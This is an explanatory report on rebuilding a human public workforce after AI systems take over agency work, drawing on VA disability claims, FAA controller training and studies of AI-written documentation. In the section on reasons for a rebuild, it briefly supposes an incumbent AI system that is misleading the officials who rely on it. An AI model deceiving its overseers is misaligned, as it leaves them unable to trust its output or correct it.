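# Whether AI tutors and simulators could shorten the rebuilding of a human public workforce

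## Returning public work from AI systems to people

A rebuild is the restoration of a workforce of people who can run a public service without the AI system that had been running it. A government would need one if it handed much of an agency's work to AI, lost the staff who used to do that work, and then wanted people back in the jobs. The AI system doing the work at that point is the incumbent system. Training replacements takes time, and in some occupations a great deal of it. One proposal is to shorten the training with AI, which could document how the work is done, tutor recruits one to one, and generate simulated cases for them to practise on. The concern is that recruits would then learn the work from the incumbent system they are meant to replace.

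### An example: veterans' disability claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation to former service members for injuries and illnesses connected with their service. A VA employee called a rater reads the medical evidence and decides how severe the condition is, how far it stems from military service, and how much the veteran should receive. Since December 2021, a tool called Automated Decision Support has done part of the preparation. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University, describes how the tool collects the veteran's records for certain medical conditions, scans them for keywords and data points, and produces a summary. The tool then orders a medical examination if the records contain too little evidence, or otherwise passes the file to a rater,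 who uses the summary as a reference.

People still decide the claims, as VA official Robert Orifici told a House subcommittee (FedScoop, *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*), but the tool's share is growing. By April 2026 it was handling about 50,000 claims a month, roughly a fifth of the department's average monthly output, and the VA plans to use it on 90% of claims by the end of 2027. Meanwhile, Haddad's analysis of official personnel data, *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (2026), counts about 2,600 claims examiners who have left since January 2025 and 19 who were hired. The VA ordinarily hires about 1,000 between January and August.

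Suppose that a few years later the tool also sets the ratings, most of the remaining raters have left, and a new government wants people to decide claims again. How would anyone know when people were able to do so?

A usable standard needs a volume, an error rate and a rule about help. The VA's own figures supply the volume and the error rate. Keller, in *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims*, gives 3,111,399 claims for fiscal 2026, an accuracy rate of nearly 94%, and an average of 69.2 days per claim in October 2026. The standard might then read: with the incumbent system switched off, the human workforce completes about 260,000 claims a month for six months running, in about 70 days on average, and at least 94% of the decisions in a random sample are correct. (Six months is an arbitrary choice, but the standard has to name some period, since an agency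 can sprint for a few weeks by leaving the hard files at the bottom of the pile.)

Each of these numbers depends on a choice. MeriTalk reports that VA officials credit automation for some of their recent speed, so without it the VA may need more raters or have to process claims more slowly. A government could reasonably accept fewer processed claims a month, but it would have to say so beforehand, or whatever the new staff manage would become the standard.

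Accuracy is harder to judge. The 94% figure is based on scoring each medical condition in a sample of approvals and denials, and the VA's target is 96%. According to KSL, errors in collecting evidence rose from about 66,000 in fiscal 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal 2026, and the share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%. The VA denies that the tool causes errors, and its press secretary points to a fourfold rise in appealed denials. More appeals would explain the higher number of errors, but not obviously the higher share of decisions sent back. The published statistics can't settle the dispute because they don't separate the tool's mistakes from people's, and they include an error only when a veteran appeals. A fair test of a rebuilt workforce would need a random sample of decisions, graded by people who have not seen the current system's answers.

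People must take the test without AI help, so that it shows what they can do alone. A rater who reads a correct summary and agrees with it may be competent or may just be accepting it, and her decision looks the same either way. Test-takers can still use ordinary databases and filing software, but not summaries, draft ratings or answer-checking from the incumbent system.

### Three reasons for a rebuild

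Why the government wants people back makes a large difference to what the trainers have to work with.

The government may return the work to people as a matter of policy, even though the system works and officials trust it. FedScoop reports that Tom Barrett, who chairs the House subcommittee on VA technology, has already called for rules under which a human always decides. A law of that kind, passed after the human raters had gone, would create this situation. Because nothing outside the government would dictate the pace, the VA could keep the AI system running while recruits trained, compare their decisions with the system's, and hand over one office at a time.

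An outage or withdrawal leaves trainers much less to work with. The system may fail, or its supplier may stop offering it or ask a price the agency can't pay. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found contractors involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave development details. Claims pile up from the first day, and the trainers have only what the agency saved beforehand.

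Officials may also distrust the system itself. It still runs and will answer any question, but they have grounds to think that its answers are wrong, or even that it is misleading them. The VA's present troubles are a mild example. In a 2025 case, the appeals board found significant discrepancies between an automated summary and the veteran's service treatment records; the department had denied a claim for asthma without giving the veteran an asthma examination. FedScoop also describes an inspector general's report on 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that left out findings in the claimant's favour. Faults like these would normally call for repairs. If the distrust went deeper, however, officials would also doubt the decisions and summaries the system had produced over the years, which are the obvious teaching material.

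The cases can overlap. For example, a system that comes back after a security breach may work perfectly even though nobody trusts it anymore.

### What the recruits would have to learn

Regulations and medical definitions set out only part of a rater's work. Experienced raters also have tacit knowledge, meaning skills they can only partly put into words, such as sensing that a thin service record means a missing file and knowing whom to call about it. Agencies may notice this knowledge mainly after they lose it. Financial Express' *Social Security Administration touts faster service despite losing 7,100 workers; advocates disagree* reports that several of the 52 benefits representatives researchers interviewed said the agency had lost many of the experienced employees who helped with complex cases and gave guidance that newer staff may not yet be able to give. The agency rejects the claim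 that service has worsened and cites shorter waits by phone and in its offices. Both accounts could be true, since average waits can fall while unusual cases get stuck.

Agencies usually pass such knowledge on through on-the-job training, in which a trainee does real work under a qualified person who can step in. For example, a new rater decides real claims, and an experienced rater checks each decision before the letter goes out. An agency with no experienced raters left can't train recruits this way, however many it has. This is the argument for a retained core of experienced people whom the agency keeps in practice so that they can do the work and train others.

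### The argument and the objection

The argument for AI-assisted retraining can be put in five premises and a conclusion.

1. Once the staff have gone, the length of a rebuild depends mostly on how long recruits take to reach the standard.
2. Much of that time goes on learning rules, studying worked cases and practising with feedback, and a shortage of experienced teachers makes it longer.
3. AI systems can write the documentation, tutor each recruit and run simulated cases, for thousands of recruits at once and with few experienced people.
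4. What recruits learn in this way carries over to real work done without AI help.
5. The AI systems needed for the training will be available, and right about the work, when the rebuild begins.
6. **Thus:** AI-assisted training could bring a workforce up to the standard much sooner than earlier methods could.

The dependence objection runs as follows.

1. Once the experienced staff have gone, the incumbent system and the records it has produced contain most of what remains of the agency's working knowledge.
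2. AI-written documentation, tutors and simulators for this work would therefore have to run on the incumbent system, draw on its records, or use it to mark the answers.
3. Training resources that depend on a system in these ways stop when it stops, or repeat its mistakes.
4. An outage and a loss of trust are two of the main reasons for wanting a rebuild at all.
5. **Thus:** AI-assisted training would fail, or would teach people the system's faults, in the cases where a government most needed it.

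The objection is aimed at the assumption that the AI will be available and right. It could succeed completely and still leave the argument standing for a change of policy, where the incumbent system works and people trust it. Equally, the argument could fail with no help from the objection, if AI-taught recruits turned out not to be much good at the real job. (Dependence for access, for accuracy and for honesty are also separate problems, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.)

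Transfer is the extent to which what people learn in training improves their performance on the job, and it has to be measured. Studies of training often report their results as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If tutored recruits average 75 on a rating exam, untutored recruits average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored recruit then does better than about 69% of the untutored group. Effect sizes let researchers compare results from different exams, but they don't show whether anybody is good enough, since both groups in the example could be far below the standard the agency needs. An effect size also applies only to the test the recruits took, so a large effect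 on an exam taken with the tutor still switched on is weak evidence of how well they work unaided.

The objection depends largely on the words "have to". A government might avoid that necessity by using an open-weight model, an AI model whose developer has published its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its output). The government could run a copy on its own machines, and no supplier could switch that copy off. It would still need to find out whether the model is good at teaching people to rate disability claims, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the incumbent system.

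### US agencies after the cuts of 2025

No US agency described here is in the position the argument imagines, because AI neither runs these agencies nor caused their staff losses. Brookings counted more than 3,600 reported AI uses across 41 US agencies in 2025, and nearly 60% of those whose deployment stage was known were still pilots or had not reached deployment. *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers*, a Nextgov article by Kristen Cordell, a former State Department adviser, and Adrian Brown, describes the cuts as political rather than technological. The United States is still a large and recent example of half the problem, since its agencies lost many people quickly and then turned to a mixture of hiring and AI tools.

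The congressional audit office gives the fullest count. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 major agencies, which together shrank by nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3%, between December 2024 and January 2026. About 378,000 left and 127,000 joined. The losses fell very unevenly:

| Agency | Change in staff | Left | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −45.6% | 2,322 | 239 |
| General Services Administration | −36.8% | 5,180 | 232 |
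| Treasury | −26.1% | 31,180 | 3,939 |
| Social Security Administration | −13.7% | 8,146 | 91 |
| Veterans Affairs | −7.3% | 56,148 | 28,732 |

Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026) reports a slightly smaller fall, 10.3%. It also reports that employees with less than two years' experience went from 16.2% of the workforce to 10.3%, which matters for training because these employees would have been halfway to competence by now.

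Hiring has since picked up but has not made up for the loss. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, the data page of the government's human resources office, shows 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025. It also shows that 141,084 people took deferred resignation, an offer of paid leave in return for agreeing to resign. Agencies have refilled 20,600 of those posts, according to an analysis covered by Newhouse (2026) in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. OPM disputed the findings and said that about 85% of those who left had not been replaced, but the two figures are compatible because 20,600 is about 15% of the 141,084.

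The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, is the clearest example of this mixture. Its purchasing workforce fell by 30% in a year. Jeffrey Koses, a senior procurement executive there, said that it had lost both longtime leaders and entry-level staff, and that the agency now had to rebuild its pool of staff, according to FedScoop's *GSA procurement leader says ‘community readiness’ poses challenge to acquisition overhaul*. By April 2026 the GSA was moving to hire about 400 people over six months, according to *GSA rebuilding staff after DOGE-driven workforce cuts*, a summary of Federal News Network's reporting by Chaedrol (2026). Two months earlier, Allen Samuel, a GSA technology official, said that AI "could help offset workforce reductions by augmenting staff capabilities", according to MeriTalk's *FDA, GSA Spotlight How AI is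 Reshaping Modernization Efforts*. Samuel also said that the GSA was training employees on AI tools, which is a different aim from using AI to train employees to work without it.

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, can't bring back the people who left under the reduction programmes, MeriTalk reports. It has therefore been hiring for the positions its managers say they must fill, while an in-house AI platform called Concierge supports the staff who stayed.

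## How long public employees take to train, and which stages AI could shorten

A new hire fills a vacancy on paper, but she adds little to a rebuild until she can do the work alone, and in some public jobs that takes years. Air traffic controllers are an unusually well-documented example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has about 11,000 fully certified controllers and wants more than 12,500, so auditors and Congress have looked closely at how it trains them. (The job hasn't gone to AI. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes a system that suggests route changes, which FAA staff are to review before anyone acts on them.)

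### From application to certification

Most new air traffic controllers have never done the job before. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) describes the stages of their training and hiring. Applicants, who must be 30 or younger, take an aptitude test of skills such as memory, planning and spatial comprehension. The FAA makes a tentative offer to those who score well enough, puts them through medical, psychological and security checks, and sends those it clears to its academy in Oklahoma City. Graduates then join one of 313 control facilities, where they study the local airspace in a classroom and on simulators before directing real aircraft under an experienced controller's supervision. A trainee in an airport tower might first qualify to direct aircraft on the ground and later those taking off and landing. Trainees become fully certified once they can work every position at their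 facility alone.

FAA officials told GAO that the whole process can take 2 to 6 years. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025) uses individual records going back to 2010 to show where in that range different recruits fall. In the 2019 figures, the latest complete ones, recruits at the simplest facilities certified an average of 1.6 years after they began training, while those at the two most complex levels took 4.3 years. At en route centres, the radar rooms that handle aircraft at cruising altitude, the average was at least 4.8 years from the tentative job offer. The FAA assigns most beginners to en route courses, so a beginner who succeeds will probably need more than four years.

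The academy takes up a small part of this. GAO says it lasts four to six months, but the courses GAO lists are shorter: 19 days of basics, then 37 days for towers, 59 for en route centres or 66 for New York's approach control. If those are teaching days, at five a week, the total is about 11 to 17 weeks, which better fits the National Academies' range of three to five months.

A third figure, that about 2% of applicants finish, comes from GAO's count of applications made in fiscal years 2017 to 2022:

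| Step | Number | Lost since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 106,533 | |
| Took the aptitude test | 32,615 | 69% |
| Received a tentative offer | 9,107 | 72% |
| Accepted it | 8,442 | 7% |
| Cleared medical and security checks | 4,619 | 45% |
| Started at the academy | 3,964 | 14% |
| Graduated from the academy | 2,610 | 34% |
| Certified or still training on the job | 2,258 | 14% |

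The last row includes people who were still in training when GAO looked, some of whom will fail, so fewer than 2% of these applications had led to a certified controller. But the 2% also makes the job look harder to enter than it is, because most applicants never took the test and a recruitment drive in 2022 brought in 57,970 applications, more than half of the total. Without that year, the share is 3.4%. Of those who took the test, about 7% had completed training or were still in it.

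For a rebuild, the more useful figure is what happened to the people the FAA had already selected and begun to pay. Of the 3,964 who started at the academy, 43% were neither controllers nor trainees by 2024. (GAO calls its data illustrative, because it had to match people by name across three FAA databases that share no common identifier. The FAA couldn't follow its own recruits from start to finish. In May 2026 the Transportation Department told GAO that the agency had built a dashboard combining the data, and GAO is reviewing it.)

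### What AI could do at each stage

An AI tutor could do very little to speed up hiring, where most of the delay comes from a queue. Medical clearance took 4 to 8 months on average between 2017 and 2022. Candidates whose answers to a personality questionnaire led to a further psychological evaluation have recently waited more than two years on average, and in August 2024 they made up about 1,200 of the 2,600 people in the pipeline. To shorten the queue, the FAA paid the evaluators more, added staff, and began moving candidates forward individually instead of making faster ones wait for slower ones. The FAA reports in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* that its new process has cut more than four months from hiring in some cases. AI could help a little, for instance by answering applicants' questions, which take the FAA's personnel staff about two hours every working day.

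AI might help more by letting recruits study while they wait to clear pre-hire checks. College programmes in air traffic control already teach some people before they are hired. Their graduates can skip the academy's basics course, and graduates of an enhanced version skip the academy and go straight to a facility. Among people with a tentative offer, 41% of those from the college programmes later certified or were still in training, against 22% of the rest. This gap overstates the programmes' effect by an unknown amount, because people who choose to study air traffic control at college are probably keener on the job to begin with. An AI tutor could give a basics course to anyone holding an offer. Nearly half of them would never clear the checks. That would be a strong objection to paying human teachers to run the course, but it is a weaker one to using an AI tutor, because each extra student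 costs little.

Tutoring has its most obvious use in the classroom stage, where it may help more by reducing failures than by speeding up graduation. Suppose, for illustration, that tutoring raised the academy's pass rate from 66% to 80%, and that the additional graduates did as well on the job as the others. The last row of the table would then show about 2,740 of the same 3,964 starters, 21% more than it does now, even if no one finished sooner.

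Whether tutoring could do that depends on why people fail. If they lack the aptitude, tutoring them through the academy only moves the failure to a control tower, where it costs more. Aptitude does matter somewhat, since 57% of people who scored 80 to 85 on the aptitude test graduated from the academy, compared with 71% of those who scored a perfect 100. But 29% of the best scorers still didn't finish, so either the test or the teaching falls well short. The teaching has known faults. Shepardson reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general listed a shortage of qualified instructors and an outdated curriculum among the academy's problems when announcing an audit of controller hiring and training (AIN, 2026). The National Academies also found that failures generally rise with the size of the intake. That might mean that people learn less in crowded classes, in which case tutoring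 should help, or that the FAA accepts lower-ranked applicants when it hires more people, in which case tutoring shouldn't help much.

On-the-job training takes the longest, and much of it is hard to replace with instruction. Air traffic controllers who already hold a full certificate and move to another facility need about a year and a half on average to certify again, and some never do. They know the general rules but have to learn the new facility's airspace and practice working it. An AI tutor could drill them on the airspace, and simulators could supply some of the practice. The FAA credits tower simulators with cutting certification time by up to 27%, but certification still requires work with real traffic.

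Trainees don't spend all their time on the job learning. When a facility is short of people, its managers assign trainees to positions they have already mastered, and their progress towards the remaining positions stops. The National Academies suggest this as a possible reason why training takes longer at the largest facilities, though they could not establish it. A better tutor would not shorten this delay, which would probably be severe at a rebuilding agency because such an agency is short of people by definition.

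### How much a faster stage saves

The value of speeding up one stage depends on how much of the path that stage takes. If a share *p* of the total time goes *s* times as fast, the new length as a fraction of the old is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

The first term is the part that stays the same, and the second is what remains of the part that got faster. (Computer engineers know the relation as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only some of it runs faster.)

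A recruit might spend 12 months in hiring, 5 in the classroom and 31 in training on the job, or 48 months in all. These numbers are assumed, although the National Academies put the time from application to firm offer at about a year, and the total is within the FAA's range. If an AI tutor halved the classroom stage, *p* would be 5/48, or about 0.104, and *s* would be 2, so the new path would take 0.896 + 0.052 = 0.948 times as long as the old one. The recruit would save 2.5 months, or about 5%. A tutor that taught the entire course overnight would save only about 10%, as would letting recruits take the course at its normal speed while they wait for clearance.

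If AI tools also cut on-the-job training by a quarter, they would save a further 7.75 months. This would shorten the whole path to 37.75 months, a total saving of about 21%, with three-quarters of it from the on-the-job stage. Halving the path would require a much larger cut to on-the-job training, from 31 months to 9.5, if hiring still took 12 months and classroom training took 2.5.

At en route centres, the classroom accounts for even less of the training time. The four months at the academy are about 7% of the 4.8 years, so halving them would save about 3.5%. AI could therefore teach a course twice as fast, as some claim, and still have almost no effect on when a controller can work alone.

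### Why an agency takes longer to refill than one person takes to train

A government can use the time it takes to train one recruit to estimate when its first replacements could be ready, but not when it will have enough of them, because recruits can't all train at once. For supervised work, each recruit needs a position to work in and a qualified person beside her who can take over.

Suppose an agency needs 500 people and has 200 such places. Each trainee holds a place for 31 months, or 2.58 years, and 80% of them pass. (These numbers are assumed too.) The number of people who qualify each year is then

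places × share who pass ÷ years in a place = 200 × 0.8 ÷ 2.58 ≈ 62

At that rate, training 500 people would take about eight years from when the first trainees start on the job, even though each successful recruit goes from application to certification in four. This crude model assumes that people who fail keep their places until the end of training, and it ignores resignations and the extra places that open up once new staff can supervise others.

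Even this rough calculation changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the classroom stage gets the first trainees to their posts 2.5 months sooner, but it gains nothing after that, because later graduates wait longer for an on-the-job training place. Cutting on-the-job training by a quarter frees each place sooner and raises the number of people who qualify each year from 62 to 83. The agency then fills its 500 posts in about six years instead of eight, although each recruit's training is shorter by less than eight months. Raising the pass rate to 90% would also increase output, to about 70 people a year.

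The FAA's experience suggests that, in practice, the number of places and teachers limits training. In its 2026 plan, the FAA states that "training capacity remains the primary constraint on workforce growth." In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025*, it attributed the academy's limit to the number of contract instructors, and added that control facilities can take only so many trainees before field training slows or gets worse. Nearly all of the academy's instructors are former controllers who have passed the age limit of 56, and many of those the FAA would like to recruit don't want to travel to Oklahoma City for part-time work. Current controllers must also oversee some of the academy's training, and short-staffed facilities may be reluctant to lend them.

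At about 150 facilities, former controllers help teach trainees in the classroom and on simulators. They can't supervise live traffic because, according to the National Academies, they aren't FAA employees and aren't up to date with how the facility works now. An AI tutor could take over a good part of their work, which would be useful because these instructors are scarce. But they already do the teaching that someone outside the working staff can do. Certified controllers still have to sit beside trainees, because they have the authority and current skill to step in, and tutoring software doesn't directly reduce the need for that.

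The FAA's hiring plans show how slowly a large intake turns into qualified staff. The agency hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026 and graduated more than 1,300 from its academy, according to AVweb's *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*. Its 2026 plan, drawn up before that result, provides for 6,900 hires over fiscal 2026 to 2028. Over the same three years, the FAA expects to lose 5,307 people, including 2,288 at the academy, 635 during on-the-job training and 717 to retirement. It expects the number of fully certified controllers to rise by only 618, from 10,694 to 11,312. Many of the 6,900 will still be in training in 2028 and certify later, and others will replace controllers who leave, so these figures don't mean that the FAA needs eleven recruits to produce one controller. But a government that promised to refill an agency within three years, and measured its progress in hires,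 could meet its hiring target every year and still end with few additional qualified staff.

FAA trainees have some 11,000 certified controllers to learn from. In April 2026 the agency had about 4,000 people in training, a quarter of whom had held certificates at other facilities, so trainees made up roughly 27% of the workforce. That is close to the average of 26% that the FAA (2012) reported for the previous forty years, when the share ranged from 15% to 50%. An agency that had lost nearly all its people to an incumbent AI system would start with a share close to 100%, well above that range.

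The nearest precedent is the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, after which President Reagan fired more than 10,000 controllers. The FAA hired over 8,700 replacements in 1982 and 1983, but the recovery lasted until 1992, even though the agency still had the controllers who had stayed at work.

Rehiring former staff is the quickest way around the shortage, while it remains possible. People who have worked as controllers, mostly in the military, skip the academy. Of those the FAA placed directly at its busier towers and approach-control facilities, 80% certified, taking roughly 2.5 years. Beginners usually certify at a smaller facility first and then transfer to one of these, which takes about five years in total. But experienced applicants must have worked as controllers for at least 52 consecutive weeks within the past five years. If skills in other agencies fade at about the rate this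 rule implies, a government has about five years to rehire staff after they leave, and it could easily be satisfied with the AI system for all of that time. The supply can also shrink for unrelated reasons. Experienced controllers fell from 37% of the FAA's new trainees in 2019 to 20% in 2023, which officials attributed to fewer people leaving military and civilian defence jobs.

### Desk jobs with a longer classroom stage

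Controllers are close to the worst case for AI-assisted training, because so much of their preparation takes place beside a working colleague. A rater of veterans' disability claims has more to learn from written rules. The time saved depends on how long each stage takes. In an assumed schedule, which isn't the VA's, hiring takes 4 months, classroom teaching and practice on old cases take 10, and supervised work on real claims takes another 10. Halving the classroom stage would save 5 of the 24 months, or 21%, compared with 5% for the controller from the same improvement. Also cutting the supervised stage by a quarter would raise the saving to 31%.

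The supervised stage should also be easier to expand for raters than for controllers. A claim doesn't change while someone checks it, so an experienced rater can check the work of several trainees in a day, while a controller's supervisor has to watch one trainee in real time and act within seconds. Recruits can also practice by deciding the rater's agency's closed claims again and comparing their decisions with the original results. The same number of experienced people ought therefore to support more recruits, and better teaching should raise the whole agency's output more than it would at the FAA.

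Two things count against this. Feedback on a claim can be slow. A wrong decision may be discovered only when a veteran appeals, and until then a trainee who has misunderstood a rule will keep misapplying it. Desk workers also rely on experienced colleagues more than their job descriptions suggest, as Social Security's benefits representatives did with complex cases.

A control tower without enough qualified supervisors has to limit its trainees or its traffic, and everyone notices the delays. A benefits office with the same shortage can let trainees decide claims unchecked. For some time, its output would look healthy and its training figures would seem to show recruits reaching full workload ahead of schedule.

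## AI-written documentation of how the work is done

Recruits can only study rules that somebody has written down. An agency that has run on AI for several years may have no usable manual, because the last one describes how people did the job before the AI system replaced them, and nobody has needed to update it. A language model could draft a new manual from whatever records the agency still has.

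### What the manual would draw on

The agency would have up to five kinds of material, all with gaps.

| Source | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and regulations | The conditions a claim must meet and who may decide it | How to apply vague terms, and what to do when evidence is missing |
| Program code | The exact calculations, limits and checks in the software | Why they are there, and anything staff did outside the software |
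| Case files | The evidence in real claims, with the outcomes | Evidence nobody looked for, and phone calls nobody noted |
| Decision logs | Each decision, its date and a stated reason | Alternatives the decider rejected, and sometimes the real reason |
| Interviews with departing staff | Warning signs, shortcuts and whom to ask | Whatever experts can't put into words or no longer notice doing |

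The model would start with the statutes, since they settle which outcomes are correct. It would split each provision into conditions, turn the conditions into a procedure, and run the procedure on test cases. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a system that does this for tax forms. It turns each box of a form into a small program, runs the programs on sample returns, and rewrites any that give a wrong answer until every box matches. The repeated checking is necessary. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, 2025) reports that general models such as GPT-4o passed only 9% to 15% of tests in the worst case when they translated tax law into software, while a team of AI agents that searched for counterexamples passed 45%. Current models are stronger than GPT-4o, but a rule about whether someone is too ill to work is far less precise than a tax form.

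The model would then read the agency's program code. Even if the incumbent system is a language model, whose rules nobody can read from its parameters, the older software that calculates and pays the benefits probably still runs underneath it. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes how an AI agent can collect the conditions, formulas and exceptions in such software, including rules it has to infer from default values or links between programs. The agent records each rule with a plain description, a confidence score and the lines of code it came from, so a reader can check the description against the code.

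Next, the model would compare the rules with the case files and logs. Where past outcomes differ from the written rules, staff either made a mistake or followed an unwritten practice. These mismatches make a good list of questions for departing staff. After the interviews, the model would draft the manual with a source for every instruction, and people who know the work would correct it.

Using several models doesn't supply information that the source documents lack. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025), a study in an IT consulting company, found that every model missed certain requirements because the source documents contained too little information about them.

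### Tests on old government software

Researchers have tested AI-written documentation mostly on old program code. Governments have a lot of this code, and few people can still read it. GAO's *Information Technology* notes that both US Treasury systems it selected as badly in need of replacement run on COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and on assembly code, which spells out a machine's individual steps. A participant in *Perfection Not Required* (2021) said the specifications for such software are sometimes kept in engineers' "gray matter storage". The Social Security Administration plans to use AI in a three-year, $1 billion upgrade of its COBOL code, according to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal (2025).

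*Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle et al., 2024) describes an early test by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The researchers used part of the VA's health records system, written in a 1960s language called MUMPS, and a file-handling program that Walmart had published in mainframe assembly. They removed the programmers' comments, had four language models write new ones line by line, and asked experienced reviewers to score both the original and the new comments. On MUMPS, the best model averaged 9.1 out of 10 for truthfulness, but only one of the four scored above 7 for usefulness. On assembly, no model scored above 7 for anything except readability.

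The assembly scores are hard to interpret, however, because the reviewers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.12 and 0.22, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 to 0.89 for MUMPS. Automatic measures of quality couldn't replace the reviewers, since none correlated with their scores at more than 0.34. Six months later, MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) reported on whole requirements documents and diagrams as well as comments. The automatic measures still didn't match the experts' judgement, and MITRE recommended close human supervision for critical systems.

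This weakens several later results that rely on automatic scoring. Lei, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, had AI agents explain 14 open-source COBOL projects, building up from single functions to files and then to whole projects. A language model acting as judge gave their function explanations 6.01 out of 10, against 5.57 for a simpler method. The gain is small, and the judge's scores are uncertain. Their search for human-written explanations to compare with is more informative. Only 243 of 2,316 functions had a comment that two reviewers both accepted as correct, which suggests that the alternative to AI-written documentation will often be no documentation.

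AI-written documentation can be quick to produce. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) reports that a system combining conventional code analysis with a language model made the analysis of 3.4 million lines of code about 3.2 to 3.3 times faster.

*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on accuracy. Experts with at least 15 years of mainframe experience wrote their own summaries of pieces of COBOL code and compared them with summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They found 22 of 30 acceptable. (The paper's text mentions 100 pieces of code, but its results add up to 30.) Eight summaries had systematic omissions. Three left out what the program does when a file error occurs, three left out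 unusual branches, and two described the data checks incompletely. A new officer can work out the ordinary case from the regulations, so she would most need a manual for the kinds of details these summaries omitted.

Colombo and colleagues also gave each summary a confidence score, based on the model's certainty about its wording and another model's estimate of how much of the code the summary covered. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 high-scoring summaries and only 6 of the other 13. Reviewers can use such a score to decide which summaries need the most attention, but they still have to check the high-scoring ones. At one bad summary in 17, a manual with 1,700 high-scoring entries would contain about 100 bad ones. The test was also fairly easy, since the code came from a demonstration program that Amazon had published. Real systems are messier in ways that are hard to imitate. *Spec2COBOLRot*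 (2026) describes an attempt to generate COBOL and then deliberately degrade it, but expert reviewers still found the results too clean.

A missing entry in the manual may do less damage than a wrong one. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments in which incorrect documentation made language models worse at understanding code, while missing documentation didn't necessarily do so. The same is plausible for human recruits, who will probably ask someone if the manual has no answer but will follow a wrong answer that is stated confidently. The drafting model should therefore mark what it could not establish, and reviewers should not have it fill every blank.

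### Asking experts, and studying what they did

Code can't show why an officer phoned one employer and not another, but a model could interview her to find out. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) describes a system that opens with an easy question on an important topic. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes one that asks harder questions of people whose answers seem more expert. It runs on the organisation's own machines, which would matter for confidential claims. The study examines whether the questions suit the person, stay relevant and avoid repetition, and whether people like the interview. None of this shows whether a newcomer could do the job from the transcript.

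AI interviewers also need a plan. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), a paper on finding out what people need from new software, reports that a model left to chat freely tends to ask generic questions early on and often fails to draw out unstated needs. A question about specific decisions, such as "Why did you approve this claim and refuse that one?", might get a better answer than "How do you assess income?", which will get the textbook one.

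A model can also document how experts work from examples of what they did, without interviewing them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 short exchanges, each ending in a pupil's mistake, with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake. The model turned these into a list of steps. About 90 people with no experience of tutoring maths read the list, then wrote replies to new mistakes. A similar group used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors, and another group had no guide.

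GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Novices without a guide averaged 0.84 points below the experts and those with the interview guide 0.43 below, while those with the model's guide roughly equalled the experts. But about four-fifths of the model's advantage over the interview guide came from higher scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The first step in the model's guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Good try". The scoring is also a weakness because GPT-4o both wrote the guide and marked the results, though a different company's model gave similar results. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of replies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54).

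The study suggests that records of expert behaviour can yield guidance about as useful as interviews can, though it doesn't show that the model found deeper expertise than the interviews did. This could help an agency whose experts are too busy to talk or have already left. However, the study's records were unusually good because each one contrasted an expert's reply with a novice's on the same problem. Agencies rarely keep such records, but they could create some by giving the same past claims to their newest officers and to their best ones before the best retire.

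### A claim with an unusual income pattern

Suppose a disability benefit goes to people whose condition keeps them from earning more than $1,500 a month. (Real schemes are more complicated.) Under the rule, officers average a claimant's earnings over the year, but they average separately any period in which her pattern of work "changed significantly". The rule doesn't define a significant change.

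A bookkeeper with multiple sclerosis received $5,400 in March and $600 in every other month. A driver with a back injury earned nothing from January to September and then $4,000 a month. Each had $12,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a month, which is below the limit. Experienced officers approved the bookkeeper and refused the driver.

The officers reached these decisions by phoning the employers. The bookkeeper's employer said that $4,800 of the March payment was arrears for work she had done before she became ill. The driver's employer said that he was working full time and coping well. The officers also knew that a claimant might try to return to full-time work and have to give up after a few weeks. They didn't hold a failed attempt against the claimant, because it was evidence that she couldn't keep the job.

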